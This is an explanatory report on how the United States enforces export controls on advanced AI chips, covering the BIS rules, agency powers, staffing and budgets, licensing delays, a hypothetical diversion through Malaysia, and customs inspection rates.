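# US Enforcement of Semiconductor Export Controls: Staffing, Inspections and Prosecutions

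## Who enforces chip export controls, and how

The United States restricts exports of advanced computer chips, the servers that contain them and the machines that make them. The controls date mainly from October 2022. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the government has expanded them intermittently since then to limit Chinese companies' access to the computing power behind the most capable AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a small agency in the Commerce Department, writes the rules, decides on licences and leads enforcement. It shares investigations with other federal agencies and relies on customs officers to stop goods at the port and on the Justice Department to prosecute criminal cases.

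Most of the law is in two texts. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department its powers. The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS writes under the Act, set out which goods need a licence, for which countries and for which buyers. Anyone who breaks the regulations also breaks the Act. Under the U.S. Code's *Penalties* section, it is unlawful to attempt, cause or conspire to commit a violation, to make false statements in export papers, or to buy, store, finance or forward goods knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. A broker or freight agent can therefore be liable as well as the exporter.

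### What needs a licence

The regulations classify advanced AI chips under code 3A090 and computers containing them under 4A090. The suffix ".z" on certain other codes marks products that reach the same performance. The newest BIS documents call these "Super Intelligence" items, following an executive order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence". Whether a sale needs a licence depends on where the chips are going, who owns or controls the buyer and, since November 2026, who will use the chips remotely.

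The simplest test of whether a chip export needs a licence is its destination. Until late 2026, the regulations required a licence to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, including China, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). On 19 November 2026, BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil through an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). BIS said these countries carry a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, meaning that goods end up with a user or country other than the declared one. Recipients with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt from the new requirement if the exporter files certain reports. The same rule formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that BIS had never enforced.

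Since November 2023, a company has needed a licence to receive these chips anywhere in the world if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, in another country under a US arms embargo, or in Macau. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters of this rule in guidance issued in May 2026. The law firm Greenberg Traurig concluded in *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* that an exporter cannot rely on the buyer's location alone.

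Under a new test based on use, exporters need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that sells large amounts of computing to such Chinese-owned companies. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the government's measure of chip capacity. Nvidia's H100 chip rates at roughly 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach it. BIS also maintains that its older ownership rule always covered chips that a Chinese company bought through someone else, or whose computing power it mainly used by remote access. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the agency's advice that companies which read the rule more narrowly should report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments contestable, so some future cases may depend on what the rule meant as well as on what the company did.

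Exporters can lawfully ship a chip that requires a licence if BIS grants one, so the same chip can reach the same Chinese city legally or illegally. In January 2026, BIS ended its presumption of denial for exports of Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents to China. It now reviews those applications case by case under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

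BIS has separate controls on chip-making equipment. In October 2023 it extended them to machines for making certain chips below a 16-nanometre threshold, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes. It revised the equipment rules again in December 2024.

Exporters can usually ship ordinary chips, the kind found in appliances and cars, without a licence. They need one when the recipient is on the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign parties that may not receive specified US-controlled goods without permission. BIS added the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in 2019. Ordinary chips matter to enforcement because weapons use them too. *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), a majority staff report from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, named four large American manufacturers whose products investigators had repeatedly found in Russian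 weapons. A listed company can try to buy through a subsidiary. BIS extended the restrictions to affiliates of listed parties in September 2025, then suspended the change from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026, according to a Federal Register notice (2025).

### Foreign-made chips and later sales

Factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips that American companies design, so controls limited to goods shipped from the United States would miss many of them. "Foreign direct product" rules therefore treat an item made abroad with specified American technology as if it were American. The Senate subcommittee traces the idea to the Cold War, and in 2020 BIS wrote a version aimed at Huawei. The version for advanced computing chips applies to every destination, and Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule did not change that.

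US jurisdiction over the goods also continues after the first sale. The regulations cover exports from the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and "in-country transfers", in which goods pass to a new user or a new use without crossing a border. Two Malaysian companies can therefore violate US law by trading a server between themselves. Under the November 2026 rule, if a foreign data centre that lawfully received its chips later starts selling large amounts of computing to Chinese-owned companies, its owner or operator needs a licence, even though no hardware has moved.

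US export controls apply abroad, but US agents have less power to enforce them there. The Act authorises investigations abroad only where "consistent with applicable law", and a US agent cannot raid a warehouse in Kuala Lumpur as he could in San Jose. US officials rely heavily on the Malaysian authorities and the companies themselves for information there.

### The agencies and their powers

Licensing officers at BIS decide on applications. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, the Departments of Defense, Energy and State also review them. These officials see a transaction before it happens and can attach conditions to a licence or refuse it.

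Export Enforcement, a separate arm of BIS, looks for violations. The Future of Life Institute's *Export Enforcement (EE)* describes the two main offices within it. Special agents in the Office of Export Enforcement carry out investigations. Analysts in the Office of Enforcement Analysis study public records, intelligence and government data, advise on licence applications, identify possible violators and help with end-use checks, which are visits to foreign companies to confirm where goods are. BIS also stations export control officers at embassies and consulates to make these visits, and sends agents from the United States to make others.

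The U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section lets BIS agents carry firearms, make arrests, execute warrants, search and seize goods, and demand business records. They can also work undercover and set up companies to do so. BIS calls their office the only federal law enforcement agency dedicated exclusively to export controls. According to its page *Office of Export Enforcement (OEE)*, cases usually come from routine review of export documents, overseas checks and information from industry.

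US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) controls ports, where its officers can hold a shipment while they check whether it is lawful (a detention) or take it into government custody (a seizure). They deal with every kind of cargo, from stolen cars to weapons, and BIS trains the officers who work on exports to recognise suspicious shipments.

Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), the investigative branch of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), is in the same department as CBP. According to ICE, HSI can investigate violations of all US export control laws and use customs and border-search authority to do so. The 2018 Act preserves these powers alongside those of BIS. The FBI, which leads domestic counterintelligence, joins cases that may involve a foreign government or its procurement networks. BIS has placed some of its agents in FBI and HSI offices.

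Only Justice Department prosecutors can bring criminal charges. A US attorney (the chief federal prosecutor for a district) usually handles the case with the department's National Security Division in Washington. BIS's own lawyers bring its civil cases.

Many investigators can open the same case, so an executive order, available from govinfo, makes the Export Enforcement Coordination Center responsible for coordinating cases and settling conflicts that agencies have not resolved elsewhere. The Center also passes information between investigators and the intelligence services. The Act requires officials to share relevant information with the other enforcement agencies, as long as sources and methods are protected.

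### One shipment, from seller to smuggler

Suppose that in December 2026 an American company sells fifty AI servers to a firm in Malaysia, which says it will install them in its own data centre. The firm is actually buying for a company in China and plans to send the servers there. In a letter to the commerce secretary, Senator Tom Cotton (2025) called Malaysia "a high-risk transshipment point for illegal chip diversion", though he credited its officials with beginning to crack down. Officials could notice signs of the diversion at several points.

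1. At the sale, the seller has to ask questions. An exporter supplying a foreign data centre must now find out how the centre vets its customers, including whether Chinese parties own or control any of them. If the centre will not answer, Holland & Knight explain, the rule presumes that the exporter knew of the prohibited use. No official is in the room, but a seller with doubts can contact BIS.

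2. Because the buyer is in Malaysia, the seller applies for a licence. Licensing officers and analysts can examine the buyer's ownership, and BIS can have someone visit the address before it decides. A dishonest buyer could avoid this scrutiny by inventing an American parent company, since the exemption then leaves only the exporter's reports to check. A dishonest seller could declare that the goods need no licence.

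3. Before departure the exporter submits an export filing, an electronic record of the parties, goods, quantity, value, destination and licence status. BIS's *Export Clearance Requirements and Authorities* require the description of a ".z" product to begin with that code, so officials can search for it. A false description defeats the search, though the declared value may still look odd beside it. Time is short. For cargo without a licence, CBP's rules in the eCFR's *Export Control* demand proof of filing only two hours before an aircraft's scheduled departure, against 24 hours before loading for a ship.

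4. At the airport, CBP officers can open the crates and compare the servers with the filing. BIS agents can also inspect the goods, stop the airline from loading them, or seize them on probable cause. The invoice must show the classification codes and a statement that the buyer may not resell the goods without authorisation. If the seller has been deceived, however, everything in the crate will match everything on paper.

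5. In transit, BIS can order the carrier to unload the servers or bring them back. A carrier that discovers a violation must notify BIS immediately. It also may not deliver licensed goods to a country that the licence and the filing do not name.

6. After arrival, an export control officer or a visiting agent can ask to see the servers in their racks. This is the first chance to test the buyer's story against the facts, and it works only if the officer comes while there is something to find. Servers that stay in place for the visit can leave the next day.

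7. When the servers leave for China, the shipment is a reexport and needs a US licence. But it starts in Malaysia, so no American customs officer handles it and no export filing goes to Washington. Malaysian officials have a hook of their own. Since July 2025, as Profit by Pakistan Today reported in *Malaysia imposes trade permit rule on U.S.-made AI chip exports* (2025), companies have needed a permit to export or transship American AI chips, with 30 days' notice. A smuggler will not give notice, but the missing permit gives Malaysia grounds to act without having to enforce American law.

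8. Once the servers are running in China, US officials may learn of them through intelligence, an informant, or a request for repairs that reaches the manufacturer. By then the hardware is out of reach, and investigators have to work backwards through the invoices.

American officials thus have the most power over the servers before they leave the country, when the deception is hardest to see. Even a thorough search at the airport would not catch a well-prepared false buyer, so investigators rely heavily on documents and on checks abroad.

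### What can follow a violation

If investigators establish a violation, BIS can close the case with a warning letter, which imposes no fine. It might do so when an honest exporter misclassified a product and little harm resulted.

An administrative case is a civil action by BIS. The agency need not prove intent, but the company has a right to notice and a hearing. For each violation, the Act permits a fine of $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also revoke licences and bar the company from exporting controlled goods, which may hurt a chip distributor more than the fine. If a further violation is imminent, BIS can issue a temporary denial order that immediately halts the dealings, even before the case ends.

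Prosecutors must prove that the violation was wilful, meaning that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. Only a criminal case can lead to prison, and an individual faces up to 20 years and a fine of up to $1 million. A convicted defendant must also forfeit the goods and the proceeds. The civil penalty can be larger than the criminal fine. If the fifty servers cost $15 million, BIS could seek $30 million for that single transaction, thirty times the Act's maximum criminal fine.

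The Act allows both civil and criminal cases over the same conduct. Neither kind of case has much effect on a buyer who stays abroad and owns nothing in the United States. BIS's most practical step against the Malaysian firm in the example may be to place it on the Entity List, so that the next American seller who checks the name will find it there.

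## How many officials do the work, and with what budget and tools

BIS polices exports worldwide with a few hundred people. Published counts disagree, mostly because some count the posts that Congress has funded and others count the people in them. GAO's workforce audit, *Export Controls* (2025), lists 585 funded positions at the end of FY2024, 52 of them vacant, which leaves about 533 people. By spring 2026, headcount had dropped by 101, or 19%, from its 2024 level, according to Office of Personnel Management figures cited in *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg investigation reprinted by Transport Topics. That implies a staff of about 430. *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (Timura and Toussaint, 2026) describes a "500-person agency", which looks like a round number.

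Fewer than half of the positions are in enforcement. In FY2024, Export Enforcement had 247 positions and Export Administration, which handles licences and writes rules, had 218. The other 120 covered management and an office that deals with foreign technology in American supply chains, such as Chinese software in cars. Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, reports in *FY27 BIS Budget* that Export Enforcement had 299 positions by July 2026.

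The number of special agents is less certain. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request*, sent to Congress in 2025, mentions about 150 criminal investigators. In November 2026 The Atlantic put the number of special agents at fewer than 200, according to RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026). Commerce said it had increased the number of agents but gave no figure. The total has probably grown since 2025.

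The budget request has no separate count of analysts. If the 150 investigators all held Export Enforcement posts, just under 100 were left for analysts, managers and the staff who enforce a separate law against joining foreign boycotts. Investigators also depend on 33 technical staff in Export Administration, who determine whether a product needed a licence and can testify about it in court.

In 2025 BIS had 12 export control officers abroad, in Beijing, Hong Kong, Taipei, Singapore, New Delhi, Dubai, Istanbul, Frankfurt, Helsinki and Ottawa. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that BIS had 25 enforcement officials overseas, but four months later The Atlantic counted about a dozen agents overseas. Kessler may have been counting posts funded for FY2026, some of which were still empty.

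There is no published count of officials who work only on chips. The agents who investigate illegal chip exports also investigate those of firearms, aircraft parts and laboratory equipment, so every staffing figure here covers all the goods that BIS controls.

The Atlantic reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had BIS agents guard him after members of his regular security detail quit. Former officials said that three or four served at a time. Commerce acknowledged temporary assignments and attributed them to the "highest level of credible threats in the Department's history", according to a statement quoted in The Daily Beast (*Top Trump Goon's Shocking Secret Bodyguard Move Exposed*). Three or four agents are about 2% of the force, and nobody has shown that the assignments harmed a chip case.

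### Growth without a plan

BIS grew from 403 funded positions in FY2013 to 585 in FY2024, an increase of 182. GAO found that 104 of the added positions went to the new supply-chain office. Export Enforcement gained 76, a 44% increase, and Export Administration gained one.

Funding roughly doubled over the same period, rising by $97 million, or 52% after inflation. Most of the new money came in FY2022 and FY2023, when Congress responded to Russia's invasion of Ukraine and funded the supply-chain office. BIS used part of a $22 million Ukraine supplement to create 57 temporary positions and later moved 56 of the hires into vacant permanent posts.

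GAO could not establish how many people BIS needs, because BIS had not worked it out. BIS last made a bureau-wide workforce plan in 2016, to guide its budgets from FY2018 to FY2022. GAO read the budget requests for those years and found no mention of the plan. BIS officials could not say whether anyone had used it, since the employees who had worked on it had left. The officials said "volatility in the fiscal environment" discouraged them from forecasting more than a year ahead.

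In a March 2024 document, BIS called for more enforcement and technical staff and said the numbers came from a staffing model. When GAO asked for the analysis behind the document, BIS sent material that did not include the model. Commerce agreed in June 2025 that BIS should write a long-term plan. In December 2025 the department told GAO that it did not intend to respond further to any of the audit's four recommendations, and all four remain open.

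### The workload

BIS says it must check more transactions every year as trade expands and the controls broaden. According to GAO, the number of licence applications processed rose by 53% between FY2013 and FY2023, to 37,943, while the number of licensing posts barely changed. Over the same period, end-use checks rose by 46%, close to the growth in enforcement posts, and preventive actions and charges, which BIS counts together, rose by 32%.

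GAO warned that the measures don't account for how long each task takes. A warning letter and a criminal charge each count as one, even though a case involving shell companies in several countries may take an agent years.

According to the FY2026 request, BIS field agents handle an average of 23 cases each, although its summary gives 26 cases and 19 further leads. FBI and HSI agents who work on similar cases typically have 6 to 10. BIS asked for 193 more agents, which it said would bring its average down to that range. If 150 agents have 23 cases each, the total is about 3,450 cases. Spread across 343 agents, that would be about ten each, and across 200 agents, about 17.

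A small part of this caseload seems to concern advanced AI chips. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* quotes a source as saying there had been "50 or 60 investigations" involving Nvidia chips and third-party companies. That would be less than 2% of 3,450. The comparison is rough because several agents may count the same case, and one chip case can involve billions of dollars.

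Licensing has since slowed. BIS processed 30,500 applications in FY2025, a fifth fewer than the average for 2019 to 2023, and the average processing time rose from 38 days in 2023 to 62 in 2025. These figures are in a 2026 letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. Licences to ship chips to allies such as Canada and Japan took longer, averaging 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association.

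A person familiar with the operations of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told Bloomberg that the fall was partly due to a 43-day government shutdown and a 15% drop in applications between 2024 and 2025. The drop in applications is a plausible cause, but the shutdown began on 1 October 2025, the day after FY2025 ended, so it cannot explain the low figure for that year. BIS's *FY 2025 Annual Report* records 35,516 other enquiries from exporters by phone and email, 4,755 more than the year before.

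The chip rule of November 2026 adds to this work. Besides the five countries described above, it requires licences for the United Arab Emirates unless every party has prior approval, as Holland & Knight point out. It also requires licences for certain transfers of advanced chips by the factories that make and package them, if the chip's designer is not approved or authorised. Designers with headquarters in Israel, among other countries, cannot qualify as "authorised". Each requirement can bring new applications, and the exemption for American-owned buyers replaces applications with reports that officials still have to read.

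The remote-access test will be harder to check than a delivery address. Investigators will have to find out who rents the computing power, and check again when the customers change. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), they may also have to add up capacity across several linked data centres. BIS had officers in ten cities in 2025, but only one of them, Singapore, is in the five newly covered countries, and none is in South America.

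BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule behind this work, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

### The money

Congress gave BIS $191 million for FY2025, the same as the year before. In March 2025 the White House budget office withheld $20 million (10.5%) that Congress had designated as emergency funding. Senators from both parties objected, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. Two months later the administration requested the largest budget increase in the bureau's history.

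| | BIS budget | Export Enforcement budget | Export Enforcement positions | Officers overseas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY2025, enacted | $191m | $87m | 247 (FY2024) | 12 |
| FY2026, requested | $303m | $192m | 473 | 30 |
| FY2026, enacted | $235m | $122m | 299 | 25 |
| FY2027, requested | $450m | $301m | 669 | 65 |

Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025) reported that the House Appropriations Committee's FY2026 bill included the full $303 million. Congress enacted $235 million, a rise of 23%, according to Torres Trade Law's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026). Most of the increase went to enforcement, but Export Enforcement received only about a third of the extra money it requested. It also received 52 of the 226 extra positions it requested, so Bloomberg's description of "hundreds" of new enforcement roles better fits the request.

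For FY2027 the administration asked for $450 million. The Office of Management and Budget put the increase at $215 million and said it would pay for hundreds of new special agents. Quoting the request, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* lists 290 agents, 57 posts for generating leads and prosecuting cases, 38 engineers and 40 more export control officers abroad. These categories must overlap, because the engineers belong to Export Administration and the other three groups add up to 387, but Export Enforcement would gain only 370 positions. Some of the 40 officers are probably among the 290 agents.

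Congress had not approved the FY2027 hiring when RedState discussed it in late November 2026, almost two months into the fiscal year. A separate House bill, H.R. 4505, would add export control officers.

Lutnick told a House subcommittee that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Penalty totals vary greatly from year to year. In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, Peters (2026), who runs Export Enforcement at BIS, counted $192 million in penalties, more than $81 million in forfeitures and $5 million in restitution for FY2025, about three times what Export Enforcement cost. The year before, by the bureau's own figures, the same items came to about $30 million, roughly a third of its cost. Whether enforcement covers its cost depends on a few very large settlements, which makes them an unreliable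 basis for a budget.

### Hiring and departures

Peters told Congress in February 2026 that the new money had arrived "recently" and that BIS would give priority to hiring. By spring, BIS aimed to have 100 more staff by July. Even if nobody else left, adding 100 people to its 430 would only have brought it back to about its 2024 size. The only public sign of how the hiring went is Commerce's statement that it has more agents.

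The best-documented losses are in Export Administration. Using LinkedIn profiles, the agency's website and interviews with people familiar with the changes, Bloomberg found that nearly a fifth of Export Administration's 218 employees had left. Ten of its 12 most senior posts had changed hands since the start of 2025. Those who left included the director responsible for semiconductor licensing and at least 15 licensing officers. An office that had worked with allies on export controls had no staff left.

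Enforcement also lost senior people. Business Standard's *Trump admin pushes out official whose unit banned Chinese vehicles* reported that Dan Clutch, a former acting director of the Office of Export Enforcement, had joined the manufacturer Caterpillar. Kevin Kurland, who had held several high-level posts in 28 years at BIS, left in December 2025. CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* reported that the post of principal deputy assistant secretary for export enforcement was vacant in November 2026. Former officials estimated that up to 50 skilled staff had left in 18 months, including the bureau's main expert on chips.

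The person familiar with BIS's operations gave Bloomberg a different account, saying many who left were disgruntled and unwilling to change how they did their jobs. New agents cannot immediately replace them, whatever their reasons for leaving. Agents use engineers' findings to obtain warrants and file charges, and BIS planned one technical specialist for about every five investigators. If it hires agents faster than engineers, cases may be delayed until someone establishes that the chip needed a licence.

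### Data systems

The Senate subcommittee that examined BIS in 2024 found that its staff relied on outdated data systems. GAO's 2025 audit explains how these systems hamper licence reviews. BIS processes applications in an unclassified database called CUESS, while the Departments of Defense, Energy and State review them in the Defense Department's classified database, USXPORTS. BIS keeps its reports on the reliability of foreign buyers on a separate classified website that few officials in the other departments can open.

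Suppose a BIS analyst has written a report doubting the Malaysian buyer in the earlier example. An Energy Department reviewer sees the application in USXPORTS, but BIS does not upload such reports there, so the reviewer may never learn of this one. Some reviewers told GAO they had recommended denying an application just to trigger the formal dispute process, in which BIS has to share what it knows. This delays honest exporters and takes up time that the few officials could spend examining suspicious ones.

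The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told GAO that it was making incremental improvements as resources allowed and that any changes to USXPORTS were up to the Defense Department. The *BIS FY2025 Congressional Budget Submission* (2024) had requested $3.5 million to begin a broader modernisation, but Congress then kept the bureau's total budget flat. The two increases in the FY2026 request were for enforcement staff and engineers.

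BIS does not seem to have a full replacement yet. In April 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) was still calling for "long-overdue modernization" of the bureau's technical infrastructure. According to Bloomberg's sources, BIS has acquired at least one new tool, a system that lets Kessler quickly check pending licences and block any of them.

### Is money or management the tighter limit?

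BIS leaders say the bureau has too little money. Kessler told Congress that agents have more cases and leads than they can handle and that the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". His own request would slightly more than double it. The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* also attributes the bureau's limited presence abroad to understaffing. The caseloads support this view, although BIS compiled the figures to justify a larger budget.

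Critics inside and outside the bureau blame its leaders. Four people familiar with the enforcement arm told CBS News in December 2026 that Lutnick and Kessler had repeatedly obstructed inquiries into suspected chip diversion. One source said the 50 or 60 Nvidia-related investigations were "macheted down" after meetings with the company's executives. The sources also said frustrated investigators began taking cases to the FBI. Lutnick's spokesman called any allegation that Lutnick had interfered "completely false". The sources are anonymous and no case file is public, so these remain allegations.

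Former employees also told CBS News that Kessler insisted on approving even minor decisions. Bloomberg's sources said he did the same in licensing, where earlier under secretaries had rarely looked at individual applications. A White House spokesman defended this "hands-on approach", saying it ended rubber-stamping, and the person familiar with BIS's operations denied that it had caused a backlog.

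The Entity List provides evidence that does not depend on anonymous sources. BIS added 465 parties in FY2023. After 9 October 2025 it added none for more than 13 months, until late November 2026, although its budget rose in that time. Listing a company takes far less work than prosecuting it, so a shortage of agents is a poor explanation for a complete stop. A trade truce with China is a better explanation. Business Standard reported that Commerce put actions restricting trade with China on hold after the truce. That would make the pause a policy decision by the administration rather than a result of how BIS is managed.

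More money would let agents pursue leads they now have to set aside, but it would do little for cases that leaders refuse to advance or licences awaiting one official's approval. On the public record, leaders' decisions and the loss of experienced staff explain more of the slowdown in licensing and listing since 2025 than the budget does. The evidence is less clear for criminal investigations, because high caseloads and the alleged interference would both reduce the number of cases.

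The FY2027 request focuses on the shortage of investigators. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* criticizes it for doing nothing to reduce the licensing backlog or improve guidance for exporters. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, similarly describes a department that stresses enforcement while engaging less with industry. Less engagement could add to the investigators' work, because exporters who cannot get an answer from BIS are more likely to break a complicated rule by mistake.

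## What share of exports customs inspects

No official figure has surfaced for the share of exports inspected by CBP officers, the last people in the American system who can physically stop a chip from leaving the country. Jacksta (2008), a senior CBP official, described the inspection process to Congress in *Export Compliance* but gave no rate. The Department of Homeland Security Office of Inspector General's *Audit of CBP Export Control Activities* (2007) criticised CBP's outbound inspections, also without giving a rate. GAO covered CBP in a wider audit of export enforcement in 2012, and Harithas's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* (2024), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, examined how smugglers get chips past customs officers. Neither gives or cites a percentage for exports inspected.

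CBP may have an unpublished figure for the share of exports it inspects. The inspector general published only an unclassified summary, and in 2012 GAO wrote a separate report on compliance and monitoring whose details the agencies considered too sensitive to release.

### From filing to seizure

The process begins with the export filing. According to the Census Bureau's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2025), exporters must file for goods worth more than $2,500 in any one commodity class and for anything that needs an export licence, whatever its value. Harithas puts the price of an Nvidia H100 chip at roughly $40,000, so even a single chip should have a filing. Most shipments to Canada are exempt because the two governments exchange import statistics instead, but the exemption does not cover goods that need a licence or are passing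 through Canada to another country.

The exporter or its freight agent sends the data to a government computer system, which returns a confirmation number. Before a ship or aircraft can leave, its operator has to give CBP that number or a note claiming an exemption. On this basis, the Census Bureau's *2026 Supporting Statement B 0607-0152* (2026) puts the response rate for required filings at 100%. But this process checks paperwork rather than cargo, so if a smuggler declares a $40,000 chip as a $2,000 part and claims the exemption for low-value goods, the carrier can still meet the requirement.

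Officials have little time to use the data, and even less for goods leaving by truck than by air. CBP's rules in the eCFR's *Part 192—Export Control* require proof of filing only one hour before a truck reaches the border. Some approved exporters can file after the goods have left. The inspector general counted 1,982 of them in 2007, when they had up to ten days to file. Goods that needed a licence did not qualify, but an approved exporter that misclassified a restricted product could have sent it abroad before CBP saw any data.

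Software then scores the electronic filings for risk. The system Jacksta described does this by comparing the data in each filing with a set of rules. CBP is looking for sensitive technology at this stage, but also for things such as stolen cars, smuggled cash, drugs and weapons. Harithas notes that customs databases also record earlier shipments, so a sudden change in what a company sends, or how often, can attract attention.

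Officers can hold a shipment when a score or a tip worries them. They might check only the documents, for example to see whether the licence covers the goods and the buyer. They can also X-ray the crate or open it.

When an officer knows what a product is but not whether it needs a licence, he asks the Exodus Command Center, an ICE office, which refers the question to the agency that controls the product. For most chips that agency is BIS. Jacksta said the center processed more than 2,300 referrals in FY2007, or about six a day. That total includes arms and other goods outside BIS's control, and many of the referrals were simple queries about a licence's history.

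GAO found that initial rulings on goods with civil and military uses took an average of 19 days in FY2007 and 30 days in FY2010, compared with the center's goal of three days. Commerce officials told GAO that they had not helped set that goal. They had their own target of 30 days and did a more thorough review at this stage than the center expected. The averages exclude questions that BIS's own agents took directly to its licensing officers. Commerce stopped tracking response times in FY2011, so it is hard to know whether they have improved.

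Because an answer takes several weeks, an officer checking an air shipment filed two hours before take-off must either delay a possibly lawful sale or let the goods go. The officer should not need to ask about AI chips if the exporter has used the ".z" code.

After an inspection, CBP either releases the goods or seizes them. CBP officials told GAO that they refer most export seizures to ICE. CBP can also fine an exporter for a false filing.

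### Why CBP looks at imports first

GAO counted 658 CBP officers on outbound work in FY2010, or 3.2% of the agency's 20,455 officers. The count is old, and it probably overstates the effort that went into technology exports, because these officers handled departing passengers as well as cargo and managers could move them to other duties at any time. Baltimore's port director told GAO that outbound officers often went to the airport to help with arriving passengers at busy times. CBP did not record how many hours its officers spent on export controls, although it was building a system to do so.

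The inspector general found in 2007 that customs officers did not consistently target or inspect outbound shipments, and blamed too few resources, poor information for monitoring the programme and no performance measures. CBP had also moved resources away from export work after the 11 September 2001 attacks. The agency accepted most of the criticism and set up an Outbound Enforcement Division in 2009.

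A later inspector general audit suggests that the problem persisted. It found that officers at many land crossings did no outbound inspections, according to HSToday. The audit covered private vehicles and pedestrians on the Mexican and Canadian borders, where the main worry was guns and cash, so it is weak evidence about air freight leaving California. But it does show how much CBP left to local managers.

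Part of the reason is CBP's mandate. Congress and the public judge the agency mainly by how well it keeps out terrorists, drugs, unsafe goods and people without permission to enter. Jacksta's testimony was about exports, but his summary of a typical day at CBP didn't include the number of exports examined. It listed 82,800 shipments approved for entry, 74,100 people arriving by ship and $88.3 million collected in duties, fees and tariffs.

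Customs agencies also have a financial incentive to focus on imports. Harithas argues that customs agencies around the world developed to collect tariffs and protect domestic industries, and that they saw exports as a source of wealth and a smaller risk. An officer who finds a false import declaration may recover revenue, while one who holds an export delays an American company's sale, usually without uncovering a violation.

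Higher tariffs have probably strengthened this pull. The White House's *The Great Transshipment Scam* (2026) cites a Commerce Department estimate that about $67 billion of goods were illegally transshipped through leading hubs in 2025, meaning they were sent to the United States through a third country to disguise their origin and avoid tariffs. Chip smugglers use some of the same hubs in the other direction, but catching them brings in no customs duty.

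CBP may also have fewer experienced officers. NTEU, the union that represents them, cites testimony by a former acting commissioner that retirements will increase by 400% in 2028, when many officers hired before July 2008 become likely to leave. If CBP cannot replace them quickly, managers will have more reason to take officers from outbound work.

### A share of what?

The share of exports inspected can be calculated against several totals. The best-documented is the number of export filings, which the Census Bureau estimated in 2025 at 16,768,118 a year. Wooden, Mangubat and Jackson, in *Census Bureau Updates*, counted 1,361,407 export shipments in January 2025, worth $134.0 billion. Twelve months at that pace would come to about 16.3 million, close to the bureau's estimate.

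The total number of shipments is much larger than the number of filings. The arrangement with Canada alone saves exporters from filing more than 12 million records a year, and many parcels fall below the $2,500 filing threshold. CBP officials told GAO in 2012 that almost 3 million shipments left the country each month, or up to 36 million a year. For the same number of inspections, a rate based on all shipments could therefore be less than half the rate based on filings.

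Licensed exports would be a smaller and more relevant total, but no public count of those shipments has been found. The roughly 30,500 licence applications that BIS processed in 2025 are a poor substitute, because BIS rejects some applications and each licence covers a set quantity or value of goods, which the exporter may send in several shipments. A count of licensed shipments would also leave out goods sent by smugglers who never applied for a licence.

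Chip exports are even harder to count. Trade statistics have categories for chips, but a chip inside a server is normally counted as part of a computer. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* estimates that about $50 billion of net American chip imports are "hidden" inside other products in this way, and exports have the same problem. Officials could count filings with a ".z" description, but that would cover only AI hardware that exporters had declared honestly, so it would probably miss most smuggling.

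The share of shipments inspected can also differ greatly from the share of chips inspected. Harithas calculates that 609 H100 chips would fit in one small freight box. If 1,000 shipments left in a month, 990 with eight chips each and ten with 600 each, officers who opened only the ten large ones would inspect 1% of the shipments but 43% of the chips.

The share depends even more on what counts as an inspection. If the software scores every filing, as Jacksta's description implies, CBP can say that it screens nearly all filed exports. A rate that counts every document check would be lower, and one that counts only crates officers have opened would be lower still. All three rates could be correct for the same year, so a percentage without a definition is of little use for estimating how likely an officer is to find a hidden chip.

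### What 705 detentions and 232 seizures can show

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* lists 705 detentions and 232 seizures for FY2025. It is tempting to divide these by the number of exports:

| Total used | Shipments or filings a year | Detentions as a share | Seizures as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export filings | 16.8 million | 0.0042% | 0.0014% |
| Filings plus the exempt Canadian records | about 28.8 million | 0.0025% | 0.0008% |
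| All shipments, at CBP's 2012 pace | about 36 million | 0.0020% | 0.0006% |

On the first line, BIS recorded one detention for about every 23,800 filings and one seizure for about every 72,300. That is roughly two detentions a day nationwide.

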